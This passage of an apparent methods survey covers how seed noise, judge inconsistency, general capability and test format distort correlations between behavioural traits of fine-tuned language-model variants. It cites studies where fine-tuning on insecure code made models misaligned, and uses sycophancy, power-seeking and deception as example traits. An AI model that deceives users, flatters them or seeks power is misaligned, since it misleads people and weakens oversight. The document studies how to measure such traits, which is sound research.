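| Judge | The judge is inconsistent, or another judge would rank the variants differently | Repeated grading and several judges |
| Training seed | The same recipe produces a different model | More training runs |

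Judges differ in severity, but this doesn't affect r if one judge scores every variant and is equally harsh on all of them. If different judges scored different variants, the differences in severity would ruin the comparison. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on a popular chatbot benchmark, in its standard set-up, to these differences.

When judges disagree about which variants score higher, the correlation suffers, and regrading with the same judge may not reveal the problem. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores 94% of the time when it graded the same responses again, but Haiku's agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate (0.63, where 1 is perfect). In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences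 between the texts. Regrading helps when a judge is inconsistent with itself, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where 44.7% of the variance was noise between repeated gradings. But it doesn't correct a judge's bias, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, concludes that repetition only makes a biased estimate more precise.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences of GPT models. But some changes to a prompt create a new test. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as noise, but treats a restructured prompt as a different test.

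Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, decide before looking at the data whether to average over a setting or report its values separately. If a result's name includes the setting, as in "accuracy with two worked examples", they report each value separately. Otherwise, they average over the setting if its values are interchangeable. On a set of science questions, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt and led by 16.6 points with two. The average, a lead of 6.4 points, hides this reversal. By the same rule, Kaplan's results with reasoning on and with reasoning off are separate measurements, and averaging them would be a mistake.

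### Why more prompts cannot remove seed noise

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent several weeks comparing training datasets for a model that reasons in Greek. When they retrained the model three times with one recipe, changing only the seed, its accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had been trying to explain. The usual error bar for their 1,000 questions, about ±3.4 points, accounts only for the choice of questions.

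Accuracy isn't a behavioural trait, and three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a similar range for compliance with harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on ordinary instructions with five seeds and tested each variant on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Randomness in the responses probably widened this range.

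If researchers train a recipe with k seeds and test each variant on the same p prompts, with one response to each, the error variance of the recipe's average score is roughly

S / k + P / p + R / (kp)

S is the variance between seeds. P measures how much individual prompts happen to favour one recipe over another, and R how much responses to the same prompt vary. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the first term, so no number of prompts can reduce it. With invented values of S = 16, P = 400 and R = 1,200, the error variance is:

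| Seeds | Prompts | From seeds | From prompts | From responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| 1 | 400 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

One seed with 400 prompts and four seeds with 100 prompts each both produce 400 responses, but the four-seed design has only slightly more than half the error. It also requires three more training runs.

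The same is true of the judge and the sampling temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more prompts and repeats does not reduce the effect of these choices. Researchers can reduce it only by varying the choices themselves.

Large batteries may already have enough prompts. Domingues and colleagues scored the same variant on different random samples of EMERGE's prompts to estimate how much the choice of prompts matters. The variant's average shift typically changed by 0.009, and the largest change for any single behaviour was 0.07. They could not estimate the effect of training noise because they had only one seed per recipe.

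### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would reappear if researchers repeated the measurement. If the true scores have variance τ² across recipes and the noise has variance σ², then

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the true variance in the example above is 32, the reliabilities for the four designs are 0.50, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.74. With one seed, reliability cannot exceed 32 / 48, or 0.67.

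Researchers can estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation. For public fine-tunes, it measured how much variants in the same family resemble each other. Here each group is a recipe, and its members are variants trained with different seeds. If B is the mean square between recipes, W the mean square within them and K the number of seeds, the reliability of a single-seed score is

(B − W) / (B + (K − 1)W)

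Schreiber and Goldstein provide data for an example. They trained each of their models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds, and measured how much more misaligned the insecure-code variant was on a ten-point scale. These are the five open-weight models with a significant difference on at least one seed:

| Starting model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
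| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Three of the five models had a significant difference on only one seed, so a study with a single seed could have reached the opposite conclusion. For all five models, B is 2.79 and W is 0.44, which gives a reliability of 0.73. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, reliability falls to 0.22 because the remaining models differ far less from each other, even though the noise is slightly lower. Reliability therefore depends on the set of variants as well as on the test, and a figure from one study may not hold in another.

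### How noise shrinks a correlation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much noise weakens a correlation. If the errors in the two scores are independent, then on average

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two traits have a true correlation of 0.6 and their scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35. With the same reliabilities, a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.59. Lin notes that established psychological tests are commonly held to reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, and that many measurements of language models fall well below that range.

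Attenuation can also change which traits seem most closely related. Two traits with a true correlation of only 0.4 but reliabilities of 0.9 each would have an expected correlation of 0.36, slightly higher than the pair above. A weak correlation between two noisily measured traits is therefore poor evidence that they are unrelated.

The same formula gives a rough check on reliability in a study that never repeated its training runs. In Hunter and colleagues' data, different models' spillover matrices correlate at about 0.7, which would be very unlikely if the cells' reliability were far below 0.7. But some of this agreement comes from drift, which makes whole columns similar across models, so scores on a single trait could still be much less reliable.

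Averaging over seeds raises reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over K seeds, where ρ is the reliability with one:

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If a trait's scores have a reliability of 0.4 with one seed, using three seeds raises it to 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. If reliability improves this much for both traits, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.40 instead of 0.24. The gains then slow, and reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 14 seeds.

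### Correcting for attenuation

Noise shrinks the correlation by a known factor, so researchers can correct for it by dividing by that factor. An observed correlation of 0.35 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 becomes 0.59. But the reliabilities are themselves estimates, and dividing by an estimate near zero gives absurd results. With estimated reliabilities of 0.05 and 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.3 becomes 2.1.

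Li and Ni show this with two measures of how difficult an image is for a model to classify. They correlated the measures across about 500 images in each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, an image dataset, using two training seeds. Some estimated reliabilities were negative. The usual correction gave correlations above one in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

Calculating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate seeds doesn't solve the problem. Li and Ni prove that, over the cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive, the correction's mean squared error (its average squared distance from the true correlation) is infinite under three conditions:

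- Once the true scores are fixed, the observed correlation is independent of the reliability estimates. Separate seeds can achieve this.
- While the second reliability estimate is positive, the first can fall in any small interval just above zero, with a probability at least proportional to the interval's width.
- The second reliability estimate is always below one.

The squared corrected value is then at least r² divided by the first reliability estimate. Its average is infinite because it involves summing 1/t for values of t down to zero. Most individual corrections may still be reasonable, but a few are so far off that they dominate the average. The risk falls quickly as the number of recipes or the true reliability rises. Capping impossible values at 1 makes the error finite but still large. In a simulation with 50 units, three seeds and reliabilities of 0.2, the error was 0.52 with this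 cap and 0.12 with no correction.

Li and Ni propose a more cautious rule. Applied to traits, it works like this:

1. Score every recipe on both traits with several seeds, and estimate both reliabilities.
2. Use an F-test, which compares the variation between recipes with the variation between seeds, to check whether each reliability is clearly above zero. If either one fails at the 10% level, report the uncorrected correlation and state that no correction was possible.
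3. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability.
4. Check whether the noise grows or shrinks with the score. If the Spearman correlation between a recipe's average score and its variance across seeds exceeds 0.5 in either direction, calculate another bound by resampling recipes, and use the larger of the two.
5. If the observed correlation comes from a different number of seeds than the reliabilities do, adjust the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
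6. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut any result outside −1 to +1 back to that range.

Using upper bounds on the reliabilities, instead of the estimates themselves, makes the correction smaller. With 50 recipes and three seeds, an estimated reliability must exceed about 0.26 to pass the test. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.7 have upper bounds of about 0.64 and 0.78, so an observed correlation of 0.35 is corrected to 0.49 instead of 0.59. If the noise follows a normal distribution, then at least 80% of the time the corrected correlation will be no larger than it would be with the true reliabilities.

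The rule often leaves the correlation uncorrected. In the simulation with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, one of the reliabilities failed the test in 87% of runs. With 500 units, the rule cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Few trait studies have close to 500 recipes, so they will usually have to report the uncorrected correlation unless their scores are already fairly reliable.

### Errors that two traits share

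Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If researchers score both traits on the same variant, an unlucky training run can affect both scores. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos' experiment, the run that scored 68.7% did worse on logic questions and ignored the requested answer format 41% of the time, compared with 3% and 10% in the other two runs. Across runs like these, logic and format-following would correlate even if no dataset affected both.

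If e is the correlation between the errors, and ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities, the expected observed correlation becomes

r · √(ρ_A · ρ_B) + e · √((1 − ρ_A)(1 − ρ_B))

If two traits are measured with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 and their measurement errors correlate at 0.5, their scores would correlate at 0.19 even if the traits were unrelated. If the true correlation were 0.6, the observed correlation would be 0.55, and the usual correction for unreliability would raise it to 0.93.

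Researchers can avoid this by training each recipe with two seeds, then scoring sycophancy on the variant from one seed and power-seeking on the variant from the other, so that the two scores don't share the chance effects of a single training run. Li and Ni did this with their two image measures, whose errors correlated at 0.28 within a run, and estimated the reliabilities from two more seeds. They then used their rule to correct the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. Separate seeds don't remove errors that come from using the same prompts or the same judge for both traits.

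Whether the effect of a seed counts as noise depends on the question. To learn whether a kind of training data usually raises both sycophancy and power-seeking, researchers need to average over seeds. But someone testing a particular finished model wants to know whether its sycophancy predicts its power-seeking. If chance during training raised both traits, the link is real for that model, and scoring each trait on a model trained with a different seed would miss it.

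### How many variants

Even with perfectly reliable scores, a correlation from a few variants is imprecise. To calculate a confidence interval, statisticians convert r to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n variants. With 20 variants and an observed correlation of 0.5, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.24. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.07 to 1.02, which converts back to correlations of 0.07 to 0.77. The traits could be almost unrelated or very closely related. With 80 variants, the interval would be 0.31 to 0.65.

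Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant correlation if one of a given size exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of variants has to be about 3 + (2.8 / z)²:

| Expected observed correlation | Variants needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 782 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |

The first column is the correlation after attenuation. Detecting a true correlation of 0.6 would take about 20 variants if the scores were perfectly reliable, but about 60 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. These figures also hold only if the variants are independent, so a study of closely related models needs more variants.

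Extra prompts or responses don't count as extra variants. Lin warns against treating 1,000 responses from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. Similarly, a study that runs 3,000 prompts on 20 variants still has a sample of only 20.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives. If none of the 276 pairs in a 24-trait battery were related, about 14 would still pass a 5% test by chance. With 20 variants, the largest correlation among them would typically be around 0.6, which can look like a strong relationship.

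The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05 / 276, or about 0.0002. With 85 variants, a correlation would have to reach 0.39 to be significant, compared with 0.21 for a single test. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real relations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank) / 276, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. Researchers who care about only a few pairs can name them in advance and correct for those alone.

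### Dividing a fixed budget

When training runs are expensive, researchers must choose between more recipes and more seeds. The table below gives the power of three designs that each use 60 runs, assuming that the true correlation is 0.6, both traits are equally reliable, and their errors are independent.

| Reliability with one seed | 60 recipes, 1 seed | 30 recipes, 2 seeds | 20 recipes, 3 seeds |
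|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 18% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 80% | 67% |

If scores are fairly reliable, training new recipes is more useful than repeating old ones. If scores are noisy, the choice matters less, and a few repeats help slightly. For a single-seed reliability of ρ, power is highest with roughly (1 − ρ) / ρ seeds per recipe, which means four seeds for a reliability of 0.2 and one for any reliability of 0.5 or more. But with only one seed per recipe, you can't estimate reliability or separate out the errors that two traits share. A reasonable compromise is to train most recipes once and a random subset twice.

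Measuring an individual cell of a spillover matrix precisely takes many repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. A correlation across many recipes can be informative even when no individual cell is precise.

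Adding a prompt usually takes less compute than another training run, even though each new prompt has to run on every variant. It therefore makes sense to add prompts until the error from prompts and responses is small compared with the error from seeds. In the earlier invented example, going from 100 to 400 prompts removed 12 units of error variance, and going from 400 to 10,000 removed fewer than four. Using the same prompts for every variant also helps, because differences in prompt difficulty then cancel out when variants are compared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that such paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller.

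Similarly, varying the judge and the rubric wording can raise reliability more than repeating the same grade. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses generalizability theory, which extends reliability theory to estimate several sources of noise at once. In simulated data, a single grade from one judge had a reliability of 0.74, and averaging five grades from the same judge and prompt raised it only to 0.78. Four grades, from two judges with two rubric wordings each, gave 0.88.

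### Where classical test theory misleads about judges

Classical test theory is a set of methods that psychologists developed to measure how reliable tests are. Some of its statistics need only one round of scores and no correct answers, which makes them attractive for checking LLM judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that three of these statistics don't measure the judge's accuracy.

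Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and produced usable verdicts for 180. It was wrong on 4.72% of the points. Zhu calculated each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones. A statistic that measured the judge's accuracy would equal 1 when calculated from the correct verdicts. The last three rows use a pass mark of five points.

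| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Actual pass/fail accuracy | 0.93 | 1.00 |

KR-20 measures whether the checklist points rank the answers consistently. It depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality, just as reliability in the insecure-code example depended on how much the models differed. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with the same error rate, depending only on the set of answers. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, although it looks like a probability of passing or failing an answer correctly. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a random sample from a longer checklist, so it counts chance variation in the choice of points as error.

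A fixed threshold for reliability can therefore mislead. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* takes reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot judge. Zhu objects that the same judge could fall below 0.7 on a set of similar responses and above it on a more varied set. In a trait study, a judge could look unreliable just because fine-tuning had barely changed the variants.

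High reliability doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a consistent bias counts as signal. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into simulated judges, and neither the reliability figures nor the usual measures of agreement with human raters revealed it. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between the judges' scores and the human scores grew with length.

Researchers need some responses with known correct scores to measure a judge's accuracy, and they need to vary the wording of its instructions to measure its sensitivity to wording. Error rates on labelled responses are more useful than a single coefficient. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the points that answers had not made and rejected 0.1% of the points they had made. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. From these figures, someone using the judge would know that it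 is too lenient and which lines to rewrite.

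## How much of the correlation is general capability?

Two traits can correlate even if the scores are precise and the judge is accurate, because both tests may also depend on how capable the model is. Across different models, the more capable ones may do better on many safety tests simply because they understand the questions better. Among variants of one model, the bigger worry is that fine-tuning can damage a model so that it gives broken or irrelevant replies. A judge may then count the same replies as evidence of several bad traits.

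### The common factor in ability tests

Models that do well on one ability test usually do well on others. To estimate general capability, researchers standardise the scores on each test and find the weighted sum that varies most between models. This sum is called the first principal component, and a model's value on it is the estimate. If every pair of K tests correlates at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance in the scores. For ten tests, that is 73% if r is 0.7 and 10% if r is 0.

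Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor across 12 tests in 591 models. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed those too similar to others. Less strict selections of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says their factor explained about 66% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance in recent frontier models.

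Krakauer argues that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share was 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four later models, from a period that includes reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. But with only four models, the first component would typically account for about 60% of the variance even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change. The 79.4% share for frontier models is also evidence against a collapse, although it comes from different tests.

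Part of the common factor reflects progress over time, because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from scores on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

Model size is another possible explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 difficult reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and Kearns interprets it as a proxy for size. When Kearns included size in the analysis and converted the scores to a logit-like scale, two smaller factors replaced this one, accounting for 41% and 36%. But converting the scores without including size produced almost the same split, so the change of scale seems to have mattered more. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original factor.

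All these samples mix models that differ in size, age and developer. Variants of one base model have the same size and pretraining, so their scores may have a much weaker common factor, or one that mostly reflects how much each fine-tune damaged the model.

### Which safety tests track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the first component to check whether safety tests measure something other than capability:

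1. They collected scores on 12 ability benchmarks for 26 chat models and standardised them.
2. They calculated the first component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and used it to give each model a capability score.
3. They reversed some of the safety scores, so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety test.

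For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. These are some of the results for the safety tests:

| Test | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
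| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't guess from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| TAP | Resists automated jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks track capability closely. Tests of moral knowledge did, while tests of what a model tends to do mostly did not. However, they warn against relying on this distinction, because a test's correlation with capability is hard to guess from its subject. On BBQ, a test of social bias, scores correlated with capability at 0.77 for questions whose scenarios contain the answer and at −0.37 for ambiguous questions.

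In a study of trait correlations, a strong negative correlation with capability matters as much as a positive one. If two tests correlate with capability at a and b, and have no other connection, they correlate with each other at about ab. Capability alone would therefore make ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate at about 0.67. It would also make sycophancy and hazardous biological knowledge correlate at about 0.58, because both increase with capability.

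A safety test that measures more than capability could still correlate highly with it, because the developers with the most capable models may also do the most safety training.

Later studies of behaviour have often found weaker correlations with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. That rating is an imperfect measure of capability, since it correlated at 0.62 with Ren and colleagues' capability score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that benchmarks for the same ability rank models similarly, while benchmarks for the same safety concept often don't. Whether a safety concept appears to track capability may therefore depend on which benchmark is used.

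The correlation with general capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the test. In R-Judge, models judge whether an AI agent behaved safely in a recorded task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, correlated at 0.66 to 0.82 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For accuracy on the safe cases alone, the correlation was 0.04 to 0.32. Each range comes from leaving out one developer's models at a time.

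Such correlations are unstable in small samples. In the same audit, across seven models, accuracy on R-Judge's safe cases correlated at −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which tests how agents respond to harmful requests. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), the general capability of eight agents that operate phones correlated at 0.91 with one measure of behaviour at safety-critical moments and at 0.24 with another. But with only eight agents, the 95% interval for the 0.24 correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.81.

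### When broken replies count as unsafe

Variants of a single model can produce a misleading correlation in another way. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with worked answers (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). They used four LoRA settings for each pairing of model and dataset, and tested the model after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts.

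Fine-tuning on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and fine-tuning on BoolQ teaches it to answer with a single word. Some variants began to answer the safety prompts this way. When a user who had confessed to a murder asked how to destroy the evidence, one variant replied "FALSE". This reply would not help anyone, but Llama Guard marked it as unsafe, as it did many of the single-letter replies. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard marked as unsafe at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the trained task.

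| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After GSM8K | After ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% |

ARC training greatly raised the apparent harm in both Qwen models but hardly changed it in the Llama models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the replies, which is higher when GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher perplexity generally had more replies marked as unsafe.

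Across the experiments, the share of unsafe replies generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the trained task kept rising.

If a judge treats incoherent replies the same way on every trait, unrelated traits will correlate. Suppose two unrelated traits each appear in 10% of coherent replies, and the judge marks half of all incoherent replies as bad on both. Variants with 0%, 20% and 40% incoherent replies would then score 10%, 18% and 26% on each trait, so the two traits would correlate perfectly. If the judge instead marked all incoherent replies as good, the scores would be 10%, 8% and 6%, and the correlation would still be perfect.

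Ability tests can miss this kind of damage. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ARC rose from 78% to 87%, even though many of its replies to safety prompts became meaningless. A model that answers everything with a letter can do well on multiple-choice tests, so a battery needs a coherence check, like EMERGE's, as well as ability tests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, although a fluent reply can have low perplexity and still be irrelevant. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the training task.

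### Adjusting for capability

If researchers have a capability score for each variant, they can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two traits would correlate among variants of equal capability. For traits A and B and capability C, it is

r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

The product r_AC · r_BC is the correlation between the traits that capability alone would produce. If the traits correlate with each other at 0.6, and with capability at 0.7 and 0.8, the product is 0.56, which leaves 0.04. The denominator, √(0.51 × 0.36) or about 0.43, adjusts for the smaller variation in each trait after removing the part that capability predicts. The partial correlation is 0.04 / 0.43, or about 0.09, so nearly all of the original 0.6 is consistent with an effect of capability.

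You can get the same figure by predicting each trait from capability with a straight line and then correlating the prediction errors. Kearns similarly controlled for model size, using curves instead of straight lines. The average correlation between the 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained.

The capability score should come from separate tests, not from the ones being correlated, because removing a component from the tests used to calculate it produces negative correlations. Krakauer removed the first component of five benchmarks from their own scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, which Krakauer takes as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general factor. But when five benchmarks contribute equally to the component, as they nearly did here, each model's five remaining scores must add up to zero. If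 these scores also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be −0.25. Only differences between pairs are informative. For example, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science was +0.59, well above the average.

### When the adjustment misleads

Partial correlation gives the right answer if the capability score is accurate and capability affects both traits. The invented examples below show what happens when either condition fails.

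| Situation | A with B | A with C | B with C | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability affects both traits | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The same, but the capability score has a reliability of 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| A affects capability, which affects B | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A and B are unrelated, but both lower capability | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.33 |

**Measurement error.** Noise in the capability score weakens its correlations with both traits, so the formula subtracts too little. In the example, the traits are connected only through capability, yet a partial correlation of 0.34 remains. This is a particular risk among variants of one model, which may differ so little in capability that noise accounts for much of the variation in their scores.

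Capability may lie on the causal path between two traits. Suppose training a model to check its work makes it more capable, and greater capability makes it more truthful. Adjusting for capability would then remove the correlation between checking and truthfulness, even though training a model to check its work would make it more truthful. A developer predicting the side effects of training should therefore use the unadjusted correlation. The correlations among checking, capability and truthfulness would be the same if capability instead affected both traits, so they can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to change capability directly, for instance by training some variants to be worse at mathematics without any trait-related content, and see whether the traits shift.

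An ability score can be a common effect of two traits. For example, a variant can lose points on ability tests by refusing to answer or by rambling. Suppose these two habits are unrelated across variants. Among variants with the same ability score, those that refuse more will tend to ramble less, because otherwise their scores would be lower. Adjusting for capability therefore creates a negative correlation between the two habits.

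It is therefore best to report the correlation both with and without adjusting for capability, and to explain how capability is thought to affect the traits.

### Matching on capability

Researchers can also compare only variants with similar capability scores. This matching doesn't assume a straight-line relation between capability and a trait, but it discards variants that have no close match. It can mislead in the same situations as partial correlation, because both hold the measured capability score constant.

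Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests of SafeLoRA show how matching can change a conclusion. SafeLoRA adjusts a finished adapter to preserve the starting model's safety. They compared it with ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B:

| Training data | Checkpoint | Accuracy | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | LoRA, most accurate | 87.3% | 17.1% |
| BoolQ | SafeLoRA, safest | 85.3% | 12.8% |
| BoolQ | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 86.6% | 17.1% |
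| ARC | LoRA, most accurate | 68.6% | 10.7% |
| ARC | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.6% | 4.8% |

On BoolQ, SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint looks better than LoRA's, but the advantage disappears when the two methods' accuracies are closer. On ARC, SafeLoRA had fewer than half as many unsafe replies as LoRA at similar accuracy, so lost accuracy can't explain much of that difference. Coherence might, since SafeLoRA also lost less coherence than LoRA on this dataset.

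### Modelling capability and propensity together

An average score can hide the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Suppose one variant tries to deceive in 30% of cases and succeeds half the time, while another tries in 15% and always succeeds. Both deceive successfully in 15% of cases. A joint model is meant to separate ability from tendency, using responses to individual questions that differ in difficulty and in the behaviour they invite.

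Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, provide a formula that covers both. They start from item response theory, which relates a model's chance of success on a question to its ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The number a determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. More ability always helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose it must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. For a propensity, θ is therefore the model's level of that propensity, and each question has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

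P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues choose A so that P equals 1 halfway between the limits, and they make the curve steeper when the limits are close together. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the one for ability.

They tested it on models whose system prompts called for different levels of four propensities, such as risk aversion. GPT-4.1 estimated the limits for each question, and they then fitted θ to each model's answers. They kept the questions easy so that ability would have little effect on the answers.

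In a separate experiment, they trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly on six ordinary benchmarks. One version used only the abilities that each question required, and another also used the question's propensity limits. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On benchmarks left out of training, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 (p = 0.007). On new questions from benchmarks included in training, the gain was only 0.0015 (p = 0.38).

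These results suggest that propensities add some information beyond ability, but they don't show how well the two can be separated in fine-tuned models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues changed the models' behaviour with prompts and reduced the influence of ability by using easy questions, instead of estimating ability and propensity from the same answers. Using easy questions may not work for a variant so damaged that it fails those too.

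## How much comes from using the same test format and prompts?

Two tests can also give related scores because they have the same format. Suppose a battery measures sycophancy and power-seeking with statements that a model can agree or disagree with. A variant that has become more likely to agree will score higher on both, even if neither trait has changed. Psychologists use the term method variance for score differences that come from how a test measures a trait rather than from the trait itself.

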